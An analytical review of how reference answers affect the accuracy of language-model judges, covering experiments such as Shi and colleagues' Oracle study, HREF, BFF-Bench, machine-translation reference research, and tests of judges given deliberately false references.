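Some of those verdicts would probably have changed with any new reference. The judges always chose the most probable next word, so the same prompt should produce the same verdict each time. But a new reference changes the prompt, and in a close case a small change may be enough to change the verdict. If each of the 23 verdicts had a one-in-five chance of flipping whenever the reference changed, 4.6 would flip on average, adding 1.4 points. Even if the new references were no better, that would account for nearly all of GPT-4o's gain under RefEval.

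Another result in the paper gives a concrete reason for this concern. Shi and colleagues also had the eleven open judges vote over several machine-written references instead of one. On LLMBar-Adversarial, their average accuracy with RefEval was 74.8% with voting and 74.9% without. The extra references presumably corrected some verdicts and made about as many others wrong. Someone who checked only the comparisons the judges first got wrong would have missed those new errors.

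The other three judges provide better evidence. The researchers did not use these judges' errors to select the 23 comparisons, so the edits could have turned correct verdicts into wrong ones, yet each judge got about six more comparisons right under RefEval. This only partly solves the selection problem, because language models tend to fail on the same comparisons and these three had probably got many of the 23 wrong too.

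The net gain of six comparisons is also small. If GPT-4.1 corrected six verdicts and introduced no new errors, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it corrected ten and introduced four errors, the figure is about 18%. Shi and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed in each direction. The eight rising scores also aren't independent confirmations, because they all depend on the same 23 texts by the same editor.

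A more convincing experiment would include randomly chosen comparisons, to find out how often an edited reference makes a correct verdict wrong. It would also have GPT-4o write a second reference for each instruction, to see how many verdicts change without human editing.

Such a study would also need several editors, because one person may read an ambiguous instruction differently from the annotators, and some edits are better than others. For example, in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a study of writing rewards based on edits, experts ranked three versions of a paragraph and put the "best" edit first, a random edit second and the first draft last. The only editor in the Oracle experiment was also a co-author, who presumably knew that the dataset was full of traps. Hiding the candidates from the editor prevented the most obvious bias, but someone who expects a trap may write a reference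 that addresses it explicitly.

Because the researchers sampled the errors at random, their result can be roughly extrapolated. At 86.8% accuracy, GPT-4o made about 42 errors, of which they sampled a little over half. If edits worked equally well on the rest, correcting the references for all 42 would fix about nine verdicts and raise accuracy by 2.9 points. Without the human labels, however, an editor wouldn't know which references to correct and would have to check all 319.

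### Scores that don't match

GPT-4o's result has a more basic problem, which is that Shi and colleagues seem to report two different scores for the same test. With RefEval and its own references, GPT-4o scored 86.8% on LLMBar-Adversarial in the Oracle table but 88.9% in another table. If 88.9% is the baseline, the edited references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by half a point, or one or two comparisons.

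The paper doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o's reference-free and RefMatch scores are the same in both tables, so a change to the whole set-up is unlikely. If the researchers ran RefEval twice with machine-written references, the two runs differ by 2.1 points, more than the edits added. If one figure is a mistake, it isn't clear which.

Llama's 4.0-point gain under RefMatch has a similar problem. The Oracle table implies that Qwen and Llama average about 80.5% with unedited references, but the paper's breakdown by model size gives 81.3%. If the 81.3% average and Qwen's score are both correct, Llama started at about 81.6% and gained 2.3 points, much like the other judges. If that average and Llama's score are correct instead, Qwen started at about 82.7% and gained nothing.

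The RefEval scores for Qwen and Llama do match across tables, so their gains of 1.9 and 1.8 points are the most trustworthy results. GPT-4.1 also gained about two points under each prompt, though the paper has no second figure to check those gains against. The experiment makes it plausible that correcting bad references helps capable judges a little. It is too small and selective to estimate the size of the benefit, and it doesn't show whether the much stronger judges of 2026 would benefit.

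### Human references help on some tasks and hurt on others

*HREF* reports a larger test using references that people wrote from scratch. Overall, these references did better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The paper also compares using human references with using none, for each task.

The test set has 1,752 pairs of answers to 438 instructions. Four people annotated each pair without seeing the reference, and agreement means how often the judge's verdict matched the most common choice among three of the four, averaged over the possible sets of three. The last column shows a method with no language-model judge, which simply picks the answer that the small model RoBERTa rates as more similar to the human reference. The first two columns are for Llama-3.1-70B, and all figures are in per cent:

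| Task | Judge, no reference | Judge, human reference | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8 | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| Reasoning over numbers | 66.8 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| Writing new text | 64.1 | 70.3 | 64.1 |
| Extracting information | 69.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 |
| Combining several documents | 63.5 | 66.0 | 55.5 |
| Classification | 66.0 | 68.1 | 61.9 |
| Rewriting | 73.4 | 75.4 | 64.8 |
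| Summarisation | 68.0 | 66.9 | 61.0 |
| Brainstorming | 65.3 | 62.5 | 48.4 |
| Open questions | 58.5 | 55.3 | 60.5 |
| Fact checking | 69.0 | 64.0 | 71.5 |

The reference helped Llama on seven tasks and hurt it on four. Whether a task has one right answer or many does not reliably predict the effect. The reference hurt on brainstorming, which has many good answers, but Llama gained 6.2 points on writing new text, such as a poem about tacos, and lost 5.0 on fact checking. The pattern also depends on the judge. With the same references, GPT-4 Turbo gained 2.8 points on fact checking and lost 0.8 on writing. Tasks average about 160 pairs, so a change of three points is only about five pairs.

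Poor references probably didn't cause the loss on fact checking. Picking the answer most similar to the reference agreed with people 71.5% of the time, more often than Llama did with or without the reference. The references therefore contained useful information, but Llama made worse decisions after reading them. Correcting such references further might not help much, because the problem lies in how the judge uses them.

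On open questions, similarity also did better than Llama, but always picking the shorter answer did better still, at 61.6%. Human references may help partly by showing the judge how long an answer should be. With them in the prompt, Llama chose the longer answer only 1.4 percentage points more often than the shorter one, a smaller bias than without them.

Judges' preferences are also a poor guide to which references will help them. *HREF* had four judges compare human answers directly with models' answers, and all four strongly preferred the models'. The paper attributes this to style. A developer who used such a judge to screen references would tend to discard the human ones, even though three of the four judges agreed more with people when given human references.

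These results also affect how far Shi and colleagues' HREF scores generalise. Human references helped Llama on all five tasks that Shi and colleagues kept, and all four tasks on which references hurt were among those they left out.

Even a correct reference can reduce the benefit of giving a judge better evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied what three judges could see across seven benchmarks. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary removed most of the benefit of showing the judges the original article. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. Perhaps the judges compared each candidate with the reference summary and relied less on the article. Because the reference was already correct, an editor could not have fixed this by correcting errors.

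### What machine translation found earlier

Machine translation researchers have studied reference quality for much longer, because their automatic measures usually compare a system's output with a human translation. They had often assumed that more accurate references would make those measures more reliable. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tested this assumption on 22 English-to-German systems in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*.

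The researchers started with the standard human translations of 1,997 news sentences and commissioned a second set from professional linguists. Other linguists then paraphrased both sets, with instructions to change as much as possible while keeping the meaning. People rated every reference from 0 to 100 for how well it expressed the source sentence. The researchers also built combined sets by taking the best-rated reference for each sentence.

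The table shows how closely the system rankings from BLEU and YiSi-1 matched human rankings, measured by Kendall's rank correlation. YiSi-1 compares words by their estimated meaning.

| Reference | Human rating | BLEU | YiSi-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard translation | 85.3 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Paraphrase of the standard translation | 81.8 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Better of two translations | 92.8 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
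| Better of two paraphrases | 89.1 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Best of all four | 95.3 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The paraphrase had a lower rating than the text it came from but made both measures more reliable. The best-rated set, rated 95.3, did no better than the paraphrase, rated 81.8. Accuracy mattered, since choosing the better of two ordinary translations also improved both measures, but so did style, which a single quality rating didn't capture.

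This seems to happen because human translators tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the original, so systems that do the same share more phrases with the reference. With standard references, the winning system's most common matches of four consecutive words or punctuation marks were phrases like the German for "he said" with its punctuation. With paraphrased references, they were more often names and facts, such as "7.5 magnitude earthquake".

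The choice of references could change which system BLEU ranked first. Freitag and colleagues tested three systems that people had rated 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8. BLEU ranked the worst of them first when it used the standard references, but matched the human ranking of all three when it used the paraphrased ones.

In an early trial in the same study, the linguists, given a milder instruction to paraphrase 100 sentences, made only minor changes, and the automatic scores barely moved. An expert who corrects a model's draft may likewise fix the mistakes and leave most of its style unchanged. That makes the Oracle experiment a better test of correctness than a complete rewrite would be, but it provides little evidence about whether judges would benefit from references in a more human style.

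These results don't transfer directly to language-model judges, which depend less on shared wording than BLEU does. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters find it harder to assess a translation whose structure differs from the source, so the paraphrases may have been better than their ratings indicate.

Training can make an automatic measure less dependent on its references too. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023), in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, compared two versions of the same translation measure and found that the one trained on human ratings was more robust to machine-translated references. Judges trained on human preferences may be similarly robust, which would fit the modest gains in the Oracle experiment, though nobody tested this there.

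*Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) concludes that very poor references are still worth avoiding and recommends dividing the budget between the quality of references and their number. Even an established competition had bad references for some language pairs in 2023. As a remedy, Freitag (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, proposed using expert ratings of the competing systems' translations to guide the construction of synthetic references.

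This has the expert select a reference instead of writing one. The 2020 study similarly chose the better-rated of two existing translations for each sentence, which raised the average rating from about 86 to 92.8. Part of that rise comes from using the same ratings to choose the translations and to score them, since a translation that raters had scored too generously was more likely to be chosen. The improvement in BLEU and YiSi-1 doesn't have this problem, because the researchers measured it against separate human ratings of the systems. For language-model judges, an expert could choose among several machine-written references, and this could be compared with editing on the same randomly chosen instructions.

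## How does the judge's own knowledge change what a reference is worth?

Most of the results so far are averages over a whole test set, which mix questions the judge could and couldn't answer without a reference. When the judge can answer a question on its own, even an expert's reference mostly repeats that answer. When it can't, the reference may be its only way to tell a right answer from a confident wrong one. Weak judges can answer fewer questions on their own, which may be why they gained more from references in the tests by Shi and colleagues.

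### When the judge can't answer the question

The clearest test of this idea uses BFF-Bench, which has 160 questions about business and finance. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote the reference answers and checked them for errors. One question asks how a firm should account for phones that it leases for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The expert answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years and charges nine months of it, $7,875, to 2023. An answer that charged only the $3,000 paid that year would look reasonable to a judge that didn't know the rule.

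The researchers added the maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which come with references written by GPT-4. Of the 40 references, 15 (37.5%) were incorrect or inconsistent, and the researchers corrected them by hand. In one, GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and calculated the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. A judge that relied on this reference would reject the right answer. The error rate doesn't carry over to letters or travel advice, because models of GPT-4's generation were most likely to make mistakes in maths and reasoning. But a judge also most needs a correct reference for those questions.

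People then marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. The analysts marked the finance answers, and both analysts and researchers marked the rest. Five models from 2024 judged the same material with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human one. The researchers split each judge's results by whether that judge had answered the question correctly itself. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human graders when it had to pick the more correct of two answers:

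| Judge | Could answer: none | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Could not: none | Could not: own | Could not: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

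When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. With human references, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Human references almost eliminated the gap for Llama, but the three other judges still did noticeably worse on questions they couldn't answer. A correct reference evidently doesn't replace all of the knowledge a judge needs to compare a long answer with it.

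Comparing kappas between easy and hard questions can mislead, because kappa depends on how many of the answers are right. When GPT-4o marked answers one at a time with human references, its kappa was 0.59 on questions it could answer and 0.81 on those it couldn't. Not knowing the answer is unlikely to have made it a better judge. Most answers to the easier questions were probably right, which raises chance agreement and lowers kappa. It's safer to compare different references on the same questions. On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, kappa was 0.30 without a reference, 0.16 with its own reference and 0.83 with a human one. The drop with its own reference is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the rise with a human reference is far outside them.

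The human references also have an advantage in this test that is unrelated to their quality. The graders used the same references and had instructions to treat them as correct even if they noticed an error. A judge given the human reference would therefore have agreed with the graders fairly often even if the reference had been wrong. This probably didn't matter much, because checking the references likely left few errors, but it somewhat inflates the highest kappas in the table.

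A good reference can make up for a large difference in the size of the judge. When judges marked answers one at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B reached an overall kappa of 0.63 with human references. GPT-4o, a far stronger model, reached 0.47 without a reference and 0.52 with its own. The two were closer in pairwise comparisons, where Qwen with human references had an F1 score of 0.85, and GPT-4o had 0.82 without a reference and 0.86 with its own. The F1 score combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of right answers it finds.

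### What a judge gains from its own answer

A judge's own answer contains nothing the judge didn't already know, yet in pairwise comparisons it helped all five judges on the questions they could answer. The most likely reason is that writing an answer first makes the judge solve the problem before it reads a persuasive wrong solution. The results of Shi and colleagues fit this explanation. Under the LLMBar prompt, the judges' own references raised the average accuracy of the eleven judges by 5.0 points on LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answer is designed to appeal, but changed it by at most 1.5 points in either direction on the other four datasets. On LLMBar-Adversarial, the judges' own references also did as well as GPT-4o's (66.7% against 66.3%), so the benefit there apparently didn't depend on a stronger model's knowledge.

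The drawback is that the judge's mistakes become part of the answer key. A simple calculation shows how much this should matter. Suppose that a judge marks single answers and accepts one exactly when it matches its own. Its accuracy is then

$$A = a + (1-a)\,w\,(1-s)$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions the judge answers correctly. On the remaining questions, $w$ is the share of candidate answers that are wrong, and $s$ is the share of those wrong answers that repeat the judge's mistake. If $a = 0.8$, $w = 0.6$ and $s = 0.2$, accuracy is about 90%. If $a$ is only 0.4, with the same $w$ and $s$, accuracy falls to about 69%. The same judge might do as well or better without any reference.

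The formula also shows that a wrong reference often leads to the right verdict by accident. If the judge and the candidate are wrong in different ways, as often happens on hard questions, their answers don't match and the judge correctly rejects the candidate. But the judge can't recognise a correct answer to a question it got wrong, or an error that it shares. Shared errors should be most common when a model judges its own answers. In the BFF-Bench study, judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers with every type of reference. The gap was particularly large when judges used their own references or none, and human references narrowed it.

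*Do Before You Judge* has the most data on self-generated references. Eleven judges from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families marked answers from three weaker models on 21 tasks. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, using their own answers as references improved only the judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. The paper stresses that this threshold will differ between datasets. We would expect some threshold from the formula, because a judge has to do better with its own references than without them, and the value of those references falls as $a$ falls.

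Using a judge's own answers as references also strengthened the correlation between a model's answering and judging abilities. After controlling for whether the judged answer was right, the correlation was above 0.5 in 22 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with none without references. But the correlation also rises when a judge becomes more accurate where it knows the answer and less accurate where it doesn't, and the BFF-Bench results show both changes, so a stronger correlation doesn't necessarily mean better judging.

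The value of a reference should also depend on how strictly the prompt ties the verdict to it. GPT-4o's own references slightly lowered its accuracy under RefMatch but not under RefEval, which gives a judge more room to recover from a mistake in its own reference. The differences are in the expected direction but too small to prove this.

### Does a person have to write the reference?

Human references differ from a judge's own in style as well as correctness. To separate the two, the BFF-Bench study compared human references with GPT-4o's on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, so both references were correct. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with the human references, 0.61 with the verified GPT-4o references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references.

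The confidence intervals for the human and the verified GPT-4o references overlap, so the human ones may have no real advantage, though the overlap doesn't show that the two are equally good. The judges marked the same answers under both conditions, so a test of the individual verdicts that changed could detect a smaller difference than comparing the two intervals can. Some advantage would be unsurprising, because the graders had used the human references as their key. The researchers conclude that correctness matters more than human authorship or style. The drop from 0.61 to 0.21 supports that conclusion much more strongly than the gap between 0.69 and 0.61 counts against it.

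This comparison leaves out the questions GPT-4o got wrong, because it had no correct answer to verify there. References made the most difference on those questions. Checking a model's references may be as good as writing new ones when the model is right, but correcting its wrong answers requires another source.

The deliberately wrong references were plausible texts containing errors. One swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, two American savings products. These references made judges reject many correct answers. Randomly chosen, unrelated references did not, presumably because judges can easily see that they are irrelevant. A plausible but wrong reference can therefore be worse than an irrelevant one or none.

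Even so, the judges didn't follow the wrong references completely. A judge that did would reject nearly every answer, right or wrong, and its kappa would be about 0. In most of the remaining acceptances, the judge wrongly claimed that the answer agreed with the reference, though GPT-4o sometimes noticed that the reference was wrong and overrode it. Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise found that scores became unreliable when a reference conflicted with what the judge believed.

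### An overall kappa can exceed both of its parts

With random references, the overall kappa on BFF-Bench is higher than the kappa for either of its two parts. This can happen because the overall kappa isn't an average of the other two, so the result need not be a misprint.

Suppose a judge marks 100 answers to easy questions, 90 of them right, and 100 answers to hard questions, 10 of them right. On the easy questions it accepts 85 right answers and 5 wrong ones. On the hard questions it accepts 5 right answers and 5 wrong ones. In both groups it agrees with the graders 90% of the time and chance agreement is 82%, so each kappa is 0.44. When the groups are combined, agreement is still 90%, but half of the answers are right, so chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80. The combined kappa is higher because the judge accepts far more answers to easy questions than to hard ones,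 which doesn't help it tell right answers from wrong ones within either group.

Elsewhere in the study, the overall kappa is also higher than the kappa for either group of questions. When Qwen 2.5 7B marked answers one at a time with human references, its kappa was 0.54 on questions it could answer, 0.57 on those it couldn't, and 0.63 overall. So the row for random references may well be correct.

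Self-generated references can raise a judge's overall kappa without raising it on either the questions the judge can answer or the ones it can't. When Phi 4 marked single answers, its own references raised its overall kappa from 0.27 to 0.47, but kappa went from 0.48 to 0.47 on questions it could answer and stayed at 0.03 on the others. Phi 4 probably just rejected more answers to questions it had got wrong. Other models tended to get those questions wrong too, so its verdicts agreed with the graders more often, but it was no better at telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. That might still be useful for ranking models on a benchmark, but it's much less useful for preference training, because a preference pair always consists of two answers to the same instruction.

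### Judges are usually too generous without a reference

A judge with neither the relevant knowledge nor a reference has to go by how convincing an answer looks. Language models write convincing answers whether or not the answers are right, so such a judge is likely to accept too many wrong ones. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested this in three languages. They first checked how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where a reference appeared in the prompt. Without a reference, the judges tended to give credit to incorrect answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings. In a subset that people had also marked, the changes mostly agreed with the human verdicts.

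Scores on a scale have the same problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 varied prompts and found that the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. Most responses seem good in isolation, so a judge that sees one at a time finds little reason to lower the score. Showing two answers together reduces the problem, so preference training with pairwise comparisons should suffer less from it.

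Judges can accept wrong answers even to questions they are able to solve. On MMLU Pro, the judges in *Do Before You Judge* overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B, among the most generous, caught 31% of the wrong answers to questions it had itself got wrong, and 60% of those to questions it had solved on another occasion. A reference would have given it the solution while it was judging, which might have helped it catch some of the remaining 40%.

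A stricter judge rejects more wrong answers, but also more right ones. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), the model in training answered some questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, correctly on all 32 attempts, so these answers weren't lucky guesses. Judges without references still rejected between 35% and 48% of them. Asking more judges would have helped little. When one judge rejected a right answer, most of the others also rejected it between 61% and 88% of the time, compared with 16% to 36% when the first judge accepted it. Different models seem to lack much the same facts, so a reference can correct errors that a panel of judges would repeat.

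With a correct reference, even a judge that doesn't know the answer can do well on such questions. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models that had answered a question wrongly still judged answers to it accurately with the reference, and that they had no significant tendency to favour their own answers. The questions had short factual answers, though, which are much easier to compare with a reference than a page of financial reasoning.

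### A frontier judge in 2026

Most of these studies used judges that are weak by current standards, and a better model can answer more questions itself. But there are some questions that no judge can answer from memory. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of 2026, on 755 such questions about perovskite solar cells. Some ask for a figure from a single paper, and others for a count, median or trend across many papers. A program calculated the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices.

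Six systems, all built on the small model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 written answers, of which only 20.4% were correct. Claude and two small open models then marked them in three ways: with the question and answer alone, with the passages that the system had looked up, or with the correct answer and a rule for how close a figure had to be. These are the kappas with the computed results:

| Judge | Question and answer only | With retrieved passages | With the correct answer |
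|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.621 |

Claude was nearly perfect with the reference and mediocre without it. The two small judges were close to chance without it, and both ranked the worst of the six systems first. That system answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time, but Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of its wrong answers.

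With the reference, Qwen3-8B had a slightly higher kappa than Claude had without it, and both agreed with the computed results about 85% of the time. The same reversal appeared in BFF-Bench, but here the lower-scoring judge is a current frontier model.

Claude's errors were also less one-sided than those of the small judges. Without the reference, it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. Since four-fifths of the answers were wrong, it rejected roughly 280 correct answers and accepted 400 wrong ones. These errors partly cancelled out, so Claude estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 23.0%, not far from the true 20.4%. Someone who checked only that total would have thought the judge much more reliable than it was. Claude accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the best of the six systems, which could query the database directly, apparently because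 a precise figure from a database query is hard to doubt without something to check it against.

The test is close to the most favourable case for references. With the correct number and a tolerance in the prompt, the judge mostly has to compare two figures, and a model couldn't be expected to remember a median over hundreds of papers. The 0.982 is therefore weak evidence of how much a reference would help Claude judge an essay. Others also can't easily check the result, because the questions, answers and verdicts aren't public. But the study does show that even a strong judge can gain a great deal from a reference. The strongest judges in Shi and colleagues' tests probably gained only a little because they already knew so much about ordinary instructions.

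### A reference fills only the gaps it covers

Retrieved passages barely helped Claude because a judge can't work out a median over hundreds of papers from eight excerpts. When a single fact settles the question, outside evidence can help more than a reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers to factual questions that reference-based labels marked wrong but human annotators judged correct. Judges gave these answers mean scores between 0.29 and 0.34 when they had only the references, and between 0.65 and 0.78 when they had relevant facts that the researchers had retrieved.

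The references in that study were mostly incomplete, not false. In a set of 624 answers, judging by the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, so a match with the reference was good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. Judges without a reference usually make the opposite error and accept too many wrong answers. Giving such a judge an incomplete reference may replace many false acceptances with a smaller number of false rejections. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the answers are right to begin with.

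A correct reference can also lack what the judge needs. In the news-summary test from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the judges had to find sentences that the original article didn't support. Judges with a correct reference summary but no article scored 0.552, no better than judges that saw neither (0.565). They needed to know what was in the article, but the reference gave them only one acceptable summary of it. When a true sentence mentioned something the reference summary had left out, the judges tended to report it as unsupported.

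## What does a judge do with a wrong reference?

A reference can be false as well as incomplete. A judge that can't answer the question correctly on its own will probably not detect the error. A judge that can may either follow the reference and mark a correct answer wrong, or override the reference. Reference adherence is the degree to which a judge follows the reference when it conflicts with the answer the judge would give without it.

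The BFF-Bench study tested this on a small scale by giving judges deliberately wrong finance references. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely judges follow the reference, using more judges and thousands of short factual questions.

### Swapping the true answer for a false one

The researchers took questions from four existing datasets: 1,000 each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. They replaced each question's true reference with a false one, in two main ways. A random swap used an answer of the same type from another question in the same dataset, so a person replaced a person and a number replaced a number. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that someone might really give.

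In one example, the question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the true answer is Gianluigi Buffon. The random swap was Joyce John II, who wasn't a footballer, and the plausible swap was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers to each question, one giving the true answer and one giving the false one. Each judge graded both candidates twice, once with the true reference and once with the false one. The grading prompt, which OpenAI published with its SimpleQA test, labels the reference the "gold target" and instructs the judge to grade the candidate against it. So when the reference is Lehmann, the judge is supposed to accept the Lehmann answer and reject the Buffon answer. Accuracy in this study means agreement with the reference the judge received, even when that reference is false.

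There were thirteen judges, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Here is the accuracy of nine of them on SciQ, in per cent:

| Judge | Random swap: true reference | Random swap: false reference | Plausible swap: true reference | Plausible swap: false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 | 44.2 | 73.2 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5 | 57.2 | 93.7 | 78.6 |
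| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 84.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 98.7 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% under random swaps and from 99.1% to 77.1% under plausible ones. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that all the judges lost a substantial amount of accuracy. GPT-5 may have been more willing to accept the plausible false answers because it wrote them, but that can't be the main explanation, since it followed the random swaps almost as closely.

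The paper's main measure is how much a judge's accuracy drops when a false reference replaces the true one, and a poor judge can look good on it. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 9.2 points under plausible swaps, while GPT-4o lost 22.0, but Llama was less accurate than GPT-4o with either reference. Even with the true answer in the prompt, Llama failed to reject 53.5% of the plausible false answers.

### Judges override more when they are likely to be sure

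SciQ produced the largest drops, probably because it asks about settled science that models have learned well. Under random swaps, GPT-4o lost 48.7 points on SciQ, compared with 27.1 on PopQA. In FreshQA, judges followed false references more closely on questions about fast-changing facts than on questions whose answers never change. That seems sensible, since a model's memory of fast-changing facts is more likely to be out of date.

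The researchers also swapped in people who were either very famous or very obscure, measured by Wikipedia page views. Judges overrode the reference much more often when it named a famous person. A judge has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to cast doubt on a reference that claims he played the Elephant Man, but it may have none that would rule out the same claim about an obscure person.

The same reasoning may explain why random swaps caused larger drops than plausible ones. Plausible swaps matter more for preference training, because a model that writes a bad reference is much more likely to name the wrong goalkeeper than to name someone who never played football.

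### Size, reasoning and the wording of the prompt

Larger judges didn't follow references more reliably. Under random swaps on SciQ, Qwen-2.5-72B lost 57.6 points and the 7-billion-parameter version lost 42.3. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model lost less than the small one, 41.1 points compared with 48.0. A larger model may be better at following instructions, but it has also learned more facts that can conflict with the reference.

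Training a model to reason before it answers seems to make more difference. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B scored 95.7% on SciQ when given plausible false references, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary version. The smaller Qwen-3-4B improved less, from 77.2% to 86.9%. The versions differ in training as well as in whether they reason while grading, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

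Asking an ordinary model to reason had mixed effects. The researchers tried several prompts with GPT-4o, and these are the drops in accuracy on SciQ and NQ-Open, in percentage points:

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 33.3 | 15.6 |
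| Reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 40.3 | 8.1 |
| Reason first, majority of several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 42.7 | 7.1 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o followed plausible false references more and random ones less. PopQA was an exception, where reasoning reduced the drop for random swaps too. The researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had followed a random false reference under the standard prompt but overrode it when asked to reason. All 50 explanations appealed to outside knowledge. In one, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and GPT-4o rejected it and gave Shere Khan as the correct answer. Because the researchers picked cases where the verdict had changed, the explanations show how GPT-4o overrides a false reference but not how often.

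The most direct instruction told the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it must not use outside knowledge to override the reference. This helped with random swaps but made little difference with plausible ones. Developers write such instructions in practice. For example, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a large model to label answers, with a grading prompt that told it to rely only on the information given.

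Wording can also make adherence much worse. With another widely used grading prompt, GPT-4o's drop under plausible swaps on SciQ was 44.0 points, twice its drop with the standard prompt. RefEval, the prompt from Shi and colleagues, also instructs the judge to follow the reference, but nobody has tested it with swapped references, so GPT-4o's adherence with it could be quite different from any figure here.

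### When the false answer is the judge's own

Lee and colleagues also asked each judge to answer the questions. Where its answer differed from the dataset's, they used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The drop in accuracy on NQ-Open almost disappeared. The researchers conclude that judges can follow a reference and fail to do so only when it conflicts with their own answer.

The result doesn't quite support this. On these questions, the judge's own answer agrees with the swapped reference and conflicts with the original. If conflict were all that mattered, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference than with the swapped one. Instead, accuracy was nearly the same with both, which suggests that the judges would follow either reference. Perhaps they weren't very confident about questions they had got wrong.

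Some of the disagreements probably weren't mistakes either. GPT-4o was asked for a word that means the separation of church and state and answered "secularism", but the dataset has "separationism". GPT-5 disagreed with NQ-Open on 351 of 1,000 questions, while Llama-3.1-70B, an older and weaker model, disagreed on only 118. GPT-5 is unlikely to know so much less, so these counts must partly reflect how the models phrase their answers.

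Still, a judge has no reason to override a wrong reference that matches its own mistake. This always happens when the judge writes the wrong reference itself, and it can easily happen when a similar model writes it.

### The same results measured against the truth

Lee and colleagues count following the reference as success, and there are good reasons to. Facts change, so a reference written this year may name the current office-holder when the judge would name the previous one. Some datasets deliberately include counterfactual answers. And a judge that overrides every reference it disagrees with can't use references to correct its own mistakes.

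In preference training, though, the aim is usually to reward true answers, so following a false reference is a mistake. If a judge can only accept or reject, every grade that agrees with the false reference disagrees with the truth, so accuracy against the truth is 100% minus the score in the swapped condition. On SciQ with plausible swaps, that gives 22.9% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for GPT-5, the most reliable judge in the study.

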